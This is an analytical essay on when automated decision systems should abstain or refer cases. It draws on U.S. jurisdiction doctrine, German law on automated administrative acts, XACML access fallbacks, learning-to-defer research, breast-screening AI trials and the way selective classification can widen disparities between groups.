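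Most federal courts of appeals have read *Steel Co.* as covering only limits on jurisdiction that come from the Constitution, and have gone on assuming jurisdiction where the doubtful limit came from a statute. Stillman considers this reading mistaken because lower federal courts have only the jurisdiction that Congress grants them, so they are as powerless without a statute as they are under a constitutional bar. Justice Thomas (2023), in *Waleski v. Montgomery, McCracken, Walker & Rhoads, LLP*, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also found the distinction hard to defend, but the Court declined to hear the case and the lower courts continued to disagree. The dispute matters for automated systems because the limits on an agency's software nearly always come from statutes or internal policy, the kind of limits that most courts of appeals have been willing to skip.

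The argument reached the Supreme Court again in *Mullin v. Doe* (June 2026). Haitians living in the United States had challenged the government's decision to end their Temporary Protected Status, which had allowed them to stay, and a trial court had granted them interim relief. Without deciding whether the courts had jurisdiction over their constitutional claim, Justice Alito concluded that it was unlikely to succeed. He called it a cardinal rule that jurisdiction comes first, but he confined the rule to final decisions. A court ruling on interim relief only predicts how the case will end. That prediction depends on both whether the court is likely to have jurisdiction and whether the claim is likely to succeed on the merits, and the court can refuse relief if the claim fails on either ground.

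This reasoning is close to the formula *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*), in which a possible lack of authority is one more source of expected error. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, in *235. Hypothetical Jurisdiction in Mullin v. Doe*, objects that a prediction about the merits is still a pronouncement on the law, from a court that may have no power to make one. He also relays a point from another law professor, Will Baude. Suppose a court thinks it 71 percent likely that it has jurisdiction and 71 percent likely that the plaintiff is right. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50 percent, so a court that considers them separately will overrate the claim. Baude's point has less force against what Alito wrote, which allows a court to *refuse* relief on either ground but doesn't say that it may grant relief on the merits alone.

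Vladeck notes that Gorsuch and Barrett did not join this part of the opinion. Only four of the nine justices therefore supported it, and it does not bind lower courts. But those four were willing to relax the order for decisions that are quick and provisional, as many automated decisions are.

### When scope depends on the merits

The most obvious objection to a gate is that a decision-maker often can't settle scope without examining the merits. Take a driver who finds passengers through an app and claims unemployment benefits when the company drops her. The state's scheme covers employees, and the company says she was a contractor. To find out, the agency has to ask who set her prices, whether she could refuse trips and how the company supervised her. Her status determines whether the scheme covers her, and it is also the main point in dispute. If the gate had to settle it, the agency would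 hold the whole hearing before officially opening the case.

Federal courts require little of a claim before they take jurisdiction over it. Under *Bell v. Hood* (1946), which *Steel Co.* reaffirms, a claim under federal law needs only to be arguable, even if it turns out to be invalid. A claim is arguable if the plaintiff would win on one reading of the law and lose on another. The court then has the power to choose between the readings, and if it picks the one that defeats the claim, the plaintiff loses on the merits. Only a claim that is frivolous, or that earlier decisions have plainly ruled out, is dismissed for lack of jurisdiction.

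This answer decided part of *Steel Co.* itself. Justice Stevens had also argued that the question about past violations was jurisdictional, which would have allowed the Court to take it first. The majority replied that this approach would turn every dispute about what the statute means into a dispute about jurisdiction, which courts would have to raise themselves even if no party had. The threshold question would then include the merits, so deciding it first would not keep the two separate.

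Under the test, the agency can rule on the driver's employment status. If it finds that she was a contractor, it has denied her claim on the merits, with reasons she can appeal. The railroad clerk's claim is different because, once the agency has confirmed that her employer is a railroad, no arguable reading of the law gives her benefits from Colorado.

The separation is not always this clean. Deciding whether a claim is arguable requires at least a brief look at the merits, and under some statutes the two questions overlap completely. *Brownback v. King* (2021) concerned a law under which a court has jurisdiction over a suit against the federal government only if the plaintiff plausibly alleges every element of the claim. The Supreme Court accepted that a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction under this law can also be a judgment on the merits. Designers who can choose what their gate checks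 will do better with facts that have little to do with the merits, such as the employer's identity or the state where the work took place. They can't always choose, because whoever writes the rule decides what its scope depends on.

Some uncertainty about scope remains even with a gate. Federal courts handle it by presuming that a case is outside their jurisdiction until the party who wants them to hear it shows otherwise. With a gate, confidence about the merits no longer counts as evidence for letting a case through. The single threshold let the system deny the clerk's claim despite an 8 percent chance that it belonged elsewhere, because the model was so sure of the merits. An agency with a gate would consider only the 8 percent. If it tolerated at most a 1 percent chance of acting without authority, it would have to find out who her employer was before ruling, even if the model had scored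 her claim at 1.

### German limits on automated rulings

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, or VwVfG) allows an authority to issue an administrative act, meaning a binding ruling in an individual case, entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment in the matter.

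An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do once the legal requirements are met, such as whether to order the removal of an illegally built shed. It has a margin of judgment when the courts accept its assessment of whether a requirement is met, as they largely do with examination grades. A vague word in a statute doesn't create such a margin by itself, because German courts usually decide for themselves what the word means and whether it applies to the case.

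Section 35a does not mention accuracy. Even if a program predicted officials' discretionary decisions perfectly, the section would not allow it to make them. The test also applies to kinds of decision, so lawmakers and lawyers can settle whether a kind qualifies before any case arrives. In Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's terms, this is a "High-Low" strategy because the work is done in advance.

Tax assessments come under a separate law, the Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*), which works case by case. Section 155(4) allows tax offices to assess taxes exclusively by automated means, using the information they already hold and what the taxpayer has declared, unless they have reason to have an official handle the individual case. Under section 150(7), a return that could lead to a fully automated assessment must include a part or data field where taxpayers can enter anything they think calls for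 an official. Under section 155(4), an entry there is one such reason, and an official must deal with the return to that extent.

The taxpayer acts as the selector. For example, a translator might deduct the cost of a soundproofed room and explain in the field that half of it is a recording studio. The software only has to check whether the field is empty. It doesn't have to understand the explanation or work out that the case is unusual. But the field works only for people who know their case is unusual and take the trouble to say so.

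German law also shows that the argument from authority has limits. Under section 46 of the Administrative Procedure Act, an act that is not void outright can't be annulled merely because the authority broke rules on procedure, form or *territorial* competence, if the breach obviously made no difference to the decision. An act from the wrong city's office can therefore stand if it is otherwise lawful. The section does not excuse an authority's lack of competence over the subject. A correct result can thus excuse crossing some boundaries of competence but not others, and the designer of a gate has to find out which kind each boundary is.

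### One access request and four results

A gate also makes it possible to tell people why they got no ruling. If the railroad clerk learns from a letter that another agency handles her claim, she can act on that, but she can't do much if she learns only that the system was unable to decide. The reason has to reach her, though, and rule engines can easily lose it.

XACML, the language for access policies, divides the work between a decision point, which evaluates requests, and an enforcement point, which guards the files and carries out the decision. Suppose an adjudicator at the labor department asks to read the wage record in a claim. The enforcement point describes the request by its attributes: who is asking, which record she wants, what she wants to do with it, and when. The decision point compares these attributes with each policy's target, a short test of what the policy covers. One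 policy has the target "reading wage records", which matches, so the decision point moves on to that policy's rules. One rule permits access if the reader is assigned to the claim, and another denies access if the reader is related to the claimant. The policy's author has specified that a denial overrides a permission.

If she is assigned to the claim and unrelated to the claimant, the result is Permit. If she is related to the claimant, it is Deny. If the engine can't check whether they are related because the register of family relationships is offline, it is Indeterminate. If she asks for a colleague's personnel file instead, the result is NotApplicable, because the target doesn't match and no other policy covers the request.

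The enforcement point then has to do something, since a file either opens or stays shut. The standard defines a deny-biased and a permit-biased version:

| Result from the engine | Deny-biased enforcement point | Permit-biased enforcement point |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | File opens | File opens |
| Deny | File stays shut | File stays shut |
| NotApplicable | File stays shut | File opens |
| Indeterminate | File stays shut | File opens |

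Nobody wrote a rule about personnel files, yet the adjudicator can read one in the second system and not in the first. Her request is decided by the fallback, which is whatever happens to a case after the system declines it. An engineer may have picked the fallback years earlier with other files in mind. If the screen just says "access denied", she can't tell whether a policy forbids her to see the file or nobody has thought about it. The standard allows a better option, which amounts to a referral, because an enforcement point may consult another decision point or reformulate the request before it falls back on its bias.

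XACML also blurs the distinction a gate is supposed to make, because NotApplicable can mean either "outside the scope of every policy" or "inside the scope, but no rule produced an answer". Suppose the adjudicator asks for a wage record, is unrelated to the claimant, and is not assigned to the claim. The target matches, but neither rule's condition holds. A rule whose condition is false returns NotApplicable, and when every rule does so, the policy generally does too. The policy covers wage records, but its result is the same as for the personnel file. The policy's author can prevent this by adding a final rule that denies every other request for a wage record.

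### Counting errors of scope

Separate results also make it possible to count each kind of error separately. Suppose that in its first year an automated system makes 40 wrong rulings on claims within its scope and 10 rulings on claims that belong to another scheme. In its second year it makes 20 errors of the first kind and 30 of the second. A single count would show 50 errors each year. Two counts show that the model has improved and the gate has got worse, perhaps because the list of railroad employers is out of date. More training data would help with the first kind of error, and a clerk with a current list would help with the second.

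The gate can stop a claim that the agency should have decided (a false abstention) or let through one that it should have stopped (a missed abstention). False abstentions tend to get noticed, because the other agency sends the claim back. Missed abstentions look like ordinary rulings in the records, so the agency has to look for them by having people check a random sample of decided claims. Similarly, Germany's Fiscal Code requires the risk-management software in tax offices to pick a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine in full. If 1 percent of an agency's rulings were outside its scope, a sample of 300 would contain three of them on average, and none about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

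A single-threshold system could keep the same two counts if somebody labeled its errors by type afterwards. The gate's advantage is that it records a decision on scope for every case, so an auditor can check that decision against the law without working out how doubts about scope affected a combined score.

### Learned selectors that stand apart from the predictor

In machine learning, the design most similar to the gate is what Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector, which computes a score *r*(*x*) from the case alone. A dependent rejector computes *r*(*x*, *h*), where *h* is the predictor, so it can use the predictor's confidence, as Chow's rule does. A third design combines the predictor and the rejector in one model, so their effects can no longer be distinguished.

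Hendrickx and colleagues list several advantages of the separated design. It works with any predictor, including one already in service, and it saves computation because the predictor doesn't process rejected cases. It also makes clear why the system did or did not answer. Its known weakness is that it often rejects the wrong cases, because it can't learn from the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor does badly on claims from seasonal workers, a selector that receives only the claims can't detect this.

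This weakness matters much less for a gate that checks authority. Whether the clerk's employer is a railroad is unrelated to which claims the model tends to get wrong, and on the argument from authority, the model's confidence should not affect the answer. An agency can use both designs in sequence, first checking scope with a gate and then applying a confidence threshold to the claims that pass. The gate also helps the threshold work as intended, because once *s* is close to zero, the expected cost of ruling reduces to 1 − *p*, the quantity Chow's rule compares with the cost of a referral.

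The agency still needs a way to check whether a rule applies. For railroad employers it can use a list, but many organizations have hundreds of overlapping rules and receive requests in ordinary language. *Which Rules Matter Now?* (Nguy, 2026) proposes a method for this situation called policy-centroid routing, which is meant to find the rules that might apply to an AI agent's proposed action before anyone judges whether the action is allowed.

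The method starts from an encoder, software that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings ideally point in similar directions. Each policy regime, such as privacy or procurement, consists of many written provisions. The system encodes each provision, scales the vector to length 1, averages the vectors and scales the average to length 1 again. The result is the regime's centroid, *c*. It encodes the proposed action in the same way to get a vector *a*, and computes the similarity

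*s* = *a* · *c*,

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. (This *s* is not the probability of being outside a rule's scope.) Every regime whose similarity reaches a fixed threshold goes forward for review by whoever has authority over it. If none does, the system abstains and the organization's declared fallback takes over. Nguy specifies that an empty result never counts as permission, which rules out the permit-biased reading of NotApplicable.

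Nguy illustrates this with an employee who wants to send two weeks of customer-support transcripts to an outside AI company to test automated summaries. In the imagined result, the system selects the regimes for procurement, privacy, information security and AI governance. Rules on cross-border transfers fall near the threshold because the request doesn't say where the AI company will process the data. The system misses the rules on keeping records because the request doesn't mention temporary copies.

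The main danger, as the miss suggests and Nguy acknowledges, is that averaging can erase a rare rule. Suppose nine of a regime's ten provisions point in one direction and the tenth, a narrow exception, points in an unrelated one. Their average, the centroid, is 0.9 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, with a length of about 0.906. An action that matches the exception exactly then has a similarity to the centroid of 0.1 / 0.906, or about 0.11. A threshold low enough to catch it would probably send almost everything to review. Using several centroids for each regime could help, but rules that depend on a combination of facts, such as a certain kind of employer in a certain place, may still be hard to capture.

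Nguy reports no experiments. The paper contains six testable claims and plans for seven studies that nobody has yet run. One planned comparison is with ordinary text search, which may do just as well. The paper also includes a small demonstration program, which Nguy does not offer as evidence that the method works. Nguy discloses being an inventor on related patent applications.

The railroad clerk's claim would be a good test. Her account of a pay cut and a resignation could resemble Colorado's unemployment rules and the federal railroad scheme about equally, since both deal with people who have lost work. A router that returned both regimes would have succeeded, because the agency would then know to check her employer against the list.

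## The case for referring only when someone else would do better

A confidence threshold depends on how sure the system is, and an applicability gate depends on whether the rule covers the case. Neither depends on how well the next decision-maker would handle the case. This is a serious omission if abstention is a way of allocating cases, because someone still has to decide the worker's claim after the system abstains. If the adjudicator who receives the claim is more likely to get it wrong than the system was, the referral delays the decision by a few weeks and makes it less likely to be correct.

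Under the single-threshold view, reviewers' mistakes count only as part of *d*, the fixed penalty for a referral. This treats reviewers as equally reliable on every kind of claim, but adjudicators have specialties and blind spots. An agency that knows these can send each claim to whoever is more likely to decide it well, after allowing for the cost of review.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this approach learning to defer. In their two-stage system, a model either answers or passes the case to an outside decision-maker. They replace Chow's fixed penalty for each referral with a loss based on the decision-maker's own errors, so that training improves the system as a whole. They treat the decision-maker as a fixed black box that may have information the model lacks. They also prove that the fixed-penalty approach is the special case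 in which the decision-maker has the same loss on every case.

One example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on tumors without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing such tumors, the model should answer despite its low confidence. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should refer patients more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

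By the same reasoning, if a judge is inaccurate or prejudiced about some group of defendants, Madras and colleagues would have a less biased model refer that group's cases *less* often. They tested the approach with three simulated decision-makers: one accurate, one strongly biased, and one unreliable on some groups. The combined system made fairer or more accurate decisions in each scenario. They used simulations because real decision data were hard to obtain, so the results show that the method can exploit known patterns of error, but not how regular real judges' errors are.

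### The optimal rule

Set the cost of an error at 1, whoever makes it. For a case *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the model's highest class probability, *e*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer would be right, and *c*(*x*) the cost of the review itself, meaning the reviewer's time and the claimant's wait. Then

- the expected cost of ruling is 1 − *p*(*x*);
- the expected cost of referring is 1 − *e*(*x*) + *c*(*x*).

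Referral is cheaper when 1 − *e*(*x*) + *c*(*x*) < 1 − *p*(*x*), which rearranges to

*e*(*x*) − *c*(*x*) > *p*(*x*).

The system should refer a case when the reviewer's chance of being right, minus the cost of review, exceeds the system's own chance of being right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves this rule for the case where review has no cost and notes that adding one is easy. As with Chow's rule, choosing the option with the lower expected cost in every case gives the lowest average cost.

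Suppose an agency's adjudicators are right on 82 percent of all claims and a review costs 0.02. An average referral then costs 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, so an agency using a single threshold would set *d* at 0.2 and refer every claim scored below 0.8. Now take two claims that differ from the average. The first is a dispute over whether a pay cut was unreasonable, and adjudicators get only 70 percent of such claims right. The second depends on whether a seasonal worker quit or was laid off, which an adjudicator can usually find out by calling the employer.

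| | Pay cut | Seasonal worker |
|---|---|---|
| Model's highest class probability | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Reviewers' chance of being right | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Expected cost if the system rules | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Expected cost of referral | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| One threshold, *d* = 0.2 | Refer | Rule |
| Comparison with the reviewer | Rule | Refer |

The two methods disagree on both claims. In 100 pay-cut claims like the first, the system would make 25 errors and the reviewers 30, and the agency would also pay for the reviews. In 100 claims like the second, the system would make 15 errors and the reviewers 3.

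A defender of the single threshold could answer that this is still Chow's rule, with a *d* that varies from case to case. That's correct, since *d*(*x*) = 1 − *e*(*x*) + *c*(*x*) gives the same decisions. The remaining disagreement is about whether, in practice, an agency can estimate *e*(*x*) well enough to make the extra precision worthwhile.

### What the agency must know about its reviewers

To estimate *e*(*x*), the agency needs a record of its reviewers' decisions in comparable past cases and the correct answers. According to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), earlier methods for teams required every reviewer's decision on every case in the training data. Most organizations have only one decision per case. Alves and colleagues therefore train a single model on the whole team's decisions, with the reviewer's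 identity as an input, so that it can learn from one decision per case. In their experiments, the model had about 2,900 past decisions from each reviewer. An adjudicator who decides 50 claims a week would need more than a year to produce that many.

Researchers disagree about how to train the rest of the system. Mozannar and Sontag recommend training the classifier and the selector together. They show that the more obvious method, which is to train the classifier alone, estimate the reviewer's accuracy separately and compare the two, can fail. In their example, the classifier can only draw a straight line between the classes, and no straight line works for the whole population. A reviewer handles one group perfectly, so the classifier should concentrate on the other, but if trained alone it is fitted to both and does badly on each. Alves and colleagues object that a classifier trained together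 with the selector will be worst on the cases meant for reviewers, and that it will have to decide those cases anyway if the reviewers are on leave. This objection is serious for an agency with high staff turnover.

Even a good estimate of *e*(*x*) can go out of date. The adjudicator who was excellent on seasonal work may retire, and her replacement has no record. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods learn from a fixed set of past decisions, and proposes learning what each decision-maker is good at while the work goes on. The cases can change as well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system was run on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, the new data differed enough from the old that its threshold had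 to be reset.

A worse problem arises when the agency has no correct answers apart from the reviewers' own decisions. If it treats those decisions as correct, *e*(*x*) is 1 for every claim by definition, and the rule becomes "refer whenever *p*(*x*) is below 1 − *c*(*x*)". With a review cost of 0.02, the system would refer every claim scored below 0.98, including the pay-cut claims that reviewers get wrong 30 percent of the time. The agency needs some check that is independent of the reviewers. Appeals help, although they cover only contested claims. On a question like whether a pay cut was unreasonable, the decision of a panel of senior adjudicators may be the closest thing to a correct answer.

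### Limited reviewers

An agency with few reviewers should pick the claims where review most improves the chance of a correct decision, which may not be the most doubtful ones. Suppose there is time to review one of two claims. On the first, the system has a 0.60 chance of being right and the reviewer has a 0.65 chance. On the second, the system's chance is 0.80 and the reviewer's is 0.95. The first claim is more doubtful, but reviewing it raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the second.

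With several reviewers, the agency can't make the best choice one claim at a time. If one adjudicator is better than everyone else at everything, the optimal rule sends her every claim. Suppose that a senior and a junior adjudicator each have time for one claim today, and that the chances of a correct decision are:

| | System | Senior adjudicator | Junior adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage dispute | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
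| Misconduct | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If the agency assigns the wage dispute first, to the best person for it, the senior adjudicator takes it and the system has to decide the misconduct claim. The expected number of correct decisions is then 0.95 + 0.70 = 1.65. If the junior adjudicator takes the wage dispute and the senior one takes the misconduct claim, the expected number is 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

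Alves and colleagues automate this kind of assignment. Their method estimates the chance that each decision-maker, including the classifier, would decide each case correctly. For a batch of cases, such as one day's intake, it then uses a standard solver to look for the assignment with the highest total of these chances, within the number of cases each reviewer can handle. Each case must go to exactly one decision-maker. The limits are used only at this stage, so the agency can change them every morning without retraining anything.

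They tested the method with a team of nine simulated fraud analysts and a classifier, which had to accept or reject synthetic bank account applications modeled on real ones. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs, the method did about as well as the alternatives or significantly better, and it lowered the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. The simulated analysts' mistakes came from a formula based on the features of each application, so human mistakes may be harder to predict.

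Daily limits don't account for the backlog. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for a referral depends on the current queue, since each new case makes later ones wait. Suppose every week of waiting adds 0.03 to that penalty. With no queue, the seasonal worker's claim goes to a reviewer, because 0.97 − 0.02 is more than 0.85. With a four-week backlog, the value of referring falls to 0.97 − 0.14 = 0.83, so the system decides the claim itself. This is efficient, but the agency would have to explain to two workers with identical claims why only one got a human adjudicator.

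### Evidence from breast screening

The best field evidence on dividing cases between a machine and people comes from breast screening. European programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and most mammograms show no cancer.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each exam independently. If either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used software that tagged exams as "normal" if it scored them as highly unsuspicious. If the radiologist judged an exam unsuspicious but the software had scored it as highly suspicious, a "safety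 net" alert marked a region and prompted a second look. The software gave no assessment of exams that scored between these two extremes.

The radiologists still read every exam, including the 59 percent in the AI group tagged "normal". After statistical adjustment, they detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 safety-net alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer.

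The exams tagged "normal" give the allocation view its best support. Among 154,891 of them in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers, or one in about 7,700 exams. They recalled 1,905 women, about 95 for each cancer found, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged "normal". Reading work would have fallen by 56.7 percent and recalls would have been 15 percent lower than in the control group, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher. But they made this calculation afterwards, and it leaves out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed.

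PRAIM has other weaknesses. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it for the exams tagged "normal" but switched to their old viewer for the harder ones. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Staff of Vara, which makes the software, co-wrote the paper. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, so it is impossible to say whether the software or the radiologists were right more often on these exams.

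A Swedish trial called MASAI avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the system sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, which cut screen-reading work by 44 percent in the interim results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. It counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This checks the readers' decisions without relying on their own opinions. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but it was enough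 to show that the AI group did not do worse by more than the 20 percent margin set in advance. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, with the same rate of false alarms. Because the AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from how the system allocated readers.

Pooled results look similar. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that using AI to sort exams for human readers left cancer detection essentially unchanged and reduced recalls by 11 percent. Detection changed little partly because each study had set its threshold to keep detection at the program's usual level.

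In November 2026 England began a trial with nearly 700,000 women. It will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two, and a specialist will still see every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. In another British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers looked again when the ordinary readers had cleared a woman but the AI software would have recalled her.

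None of these systems applies the full rule for learning to defer. PRAIM's software, for example, uses thresholds on its own score and doesn't estimate how well a particular radiologist would do on a particular image. The trials support the broader claim that a good division of cases can match or beat the usual practice with less human work. They don't show how much an agency would gain by modeling its reviewers individually. The "normal" tag may also have influenced the radiologists who saw it.

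### Who is allowed to decide

Suppose Colorado's adjudicators are right on 95 percent of disputed pay cuts and the Railroad Retirement Board's staff on 80 percent. An agency that compared only accuracy and cost would keep the railroad clerk's claim in Colorado. According to the argument from authority, however, Colorado's better record does not entitle it to decide her claim.

Defenders of the allocation view can reply that authority belongs in the problem as a constraint. The solver that Alves and colleagues use already handles constraints, so an agency could add one that prevents it from assigning a claim to any person or system without the authority to decide it. Given the German limit on automated rulings, this constraint would exclude the system from every decision that involves discretion. For the clerk's claim, it would exclude the system and everyone in Colorado's labor department.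 If the agency had not listed the federal board as a possible destination, the solver would find no valid assignment, which would at least alert someone to the problem.

This is a good reply, because no advantage in accuracy can outweigh a constraint. But the agency can't learn from records of past performance which pairings to bar. For that it needs the same information that an applicability gate requires.

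Once the constraints are in place, the agency can also work out how much each one worsens the results by comparing the best assignment with and without it. PRAIM's calculation makes this comparison for the German practice of having two radiologists read every exam, which is based on a binding national guideline. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI may replace double reading, after an assessment of the risks, benefits and legal implications, rather than taking the result as permission to end the practice.

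## The case against easy referral

Under Chow's rule, an agency chooses *d*, the cost of a referral, but the claimant bears much of that cost. She may go a month without income while she waits for an adjudicator, and that loss won't appear in the agency's budget. People who object to easy referral argue that declining to rule is itself a decision about her, and that whoever makes it owes her a justification.

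### The duty to decide

A statute of 1790 let French judges send doubtful points of interpretation to the legislature, and the parties had to wait for a reply. Article 4 of the Civil Code of 1804 ended this practice. A judge who refuses to rule on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or inadequate can face prosecution for denial of justice. A judge also cannot refuse because facts are missing, since rules on the burden of proof settle who loses when nobody can establish what happened.

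International lawyers still argue about whether a court may declare a *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"), meaning that the law does not settle the question. Hersch Lauterpacht thought international courts may never do so. Julius Stone objected that a court forced to answer where the law has a gap must invent the law it applies. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said it could not conclude definitively whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Judge Higgins dissented, calling this a non liquet and arguing that the Court should have answered. Judge Vereshchetin defended the Court, saying that it was giving advice and had no dispute to settle. Stone's objection also applies to software, because a program that must answer every claim will fill gaps in the rule that nobody authorized it to fill.

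American federal courts have a duty to decide cases within their jurisdiction, which is the counterpart of the rule in *Steel Co.* In *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821), the Supreme Court said that it had no more right to refuse jurisdiction it has than to usurp jurisdiction it lacks. Gardner explains in *Abstention at the Border* (2019) that the modern Court bases this duty on the separation of powers. Congress defines what the courts decide, so a court that turns away a case within its jurisdiction encroaches on Congress's power. By the same reasoning, an agency that sends away a claim within its scope disobeys the legislature as much as one that rules on a railroad worker's claim.

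Scholars disagree about how strict the duty is. Martin Redish argued that judges have no legitimate power to give up jurisdiction, and David Shapiro replied that they have traditionally used discretion at its edges. The Supreme Court has never fully adopted Redish's view, but it has since cut back the doctrines Shapiro relied on.

Gardner criticizes "international comity abstention", a vague ground for declining cases. Lower courts have used it when a case seemed politically sensitive, when a foreign court was hearing a parallel suit, and when American and foreign law might conflict. One appeals court weighed eight factors in one case and a different set of ten in another. She wants judges to drop the label and state narrower grounds that they can justify separately. An agency whose system returns only "referred" has the same problem, because nobody can check whether there was a good reason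 to refer the case.

The legal duty to decide has limits as an argument about software. It falls on the court or agency as a whole, so if a program passes a claim to a human adjudicator there, nobody has refused to decide it yet. The duty also applies only to claims within the court's or agency's jurisdiction, so it doesn't help the railroad clerk. Critics who think individual referrals need justifying have to show how referrals affect people.

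### Higher average accuracy, wider gaps

A system that abstains when it is unsure can become more accurate on average but less accurate for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this especially where models had learned misleading shortcuts. For example, a model might learn to treat "did not return to work" in an employer's record as strong evidence that the worker quit. This is usually right for permanent staff, but for seasonal workers the same words often mean that the season ended, and the model denies their claims just as confidently.

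Suppose 900 permanent and 100 seasonal workers claim benefits, and the system refers every claim with a low confidence score:

| | Permanent workers | Seasonal workers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on high-score claims | 594 of 600 | 20 of 50 | 614 of 650 |
| Correct answers on low-score claims | 240 of 300 | 25 of 50 | 265 of 350 |
| Accuracy if the system decides every claim | 92.7% | 45% | 87.9% |
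| Accuracy if it refers low-score claims | 99% | 40% | 94.5% |

An agency that tracks only overall accuracy will see it rise from 87.9 to 94.5 percent, but will miss its fall from 45 to 40 percent for seasonal workers. The system also refers half of seasonal workers' claims, compared with a third of permanent workers' claims, so seasonal workers wait more often.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus that confidence when its answer is wrong. Zero confidence means a toss-up. Raising the threshold removes the cases with margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 1 in the first group and −0.5 in the second. A threshold of 1 raises accuracy from 84 to 96 percent in the first group but lowers it from 31 to 18 percent in the second,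 because most of the second group's confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves that includes the bell curve, whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on whether the model gets at least half of the group's cases right before it starts abstaining.

In one study of five collections of photographs, texts and X-rays, average accuracy rose with abstention on all five. When a model sorted faces by hair color, using gender as a shortcut, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent and the next-worst group's from 77 to 95 percent, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

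Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on the X-ray task can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose illness may have gone unnoticed.

Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which earlier work had found shortcuts, so their results don't show how common the problem is. They also found a partial remedy, which was to train models to minimize the error of the worst-served group. The groups then had similar accuracy before any abstention, and abstention helped all of them. To train models this way, the agency would need to know which group each past claimant belonged to.

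### A separate error limit for each group

An agency that can't retrain its model could instead set a threshold for each group, so that every group gets the same limit on errors. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to do this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv, they use labeled cases to find thresholds that come with a guarantee. They calculate a threshold for each group and each broader category, and divide the permitted probability of failure among them so that all the limits hold at the same time. If a group has too few labeled cases, the system uses the broader category's threshold.

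In one experiment, small language models answered school science questions, with a limit of 10 percent errors. When the test contained more hard questions than the calibration data, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47 percent of trials with a single threshold, but in none with separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. This caution left many more questions unanswered. When difficulty did not shift, the full method reduced Qwen's average error rate from 7.0 to 1.8 percent, but the share of questions it answered fell from 85 to 48 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from about 70 to 48 percent.

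Salem and colleagues then tested how much of the protection came from treating groups separately. They set the single threshold to the same coverage as their method, and in five of six comparisons it protected the worst-off group about equally well. Most of the benefit therefore came from answering fewer questions. Their method still has the advantage of finding a safe level of coverage by itself.

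This remedy is awkward for anyone worried about referrals, because it limits errors in each group by referring many more people. The experiments also grouped questions by difficulty, so they don't show how the method would treat groups of claimants. The measure of harm covers only answered questions, so a group whose questions all go unanswered counts as perfectly protected. Salem and colleagues warn that groups with high error rates will get less service, and advise operators to monitor how often the system answers each group.

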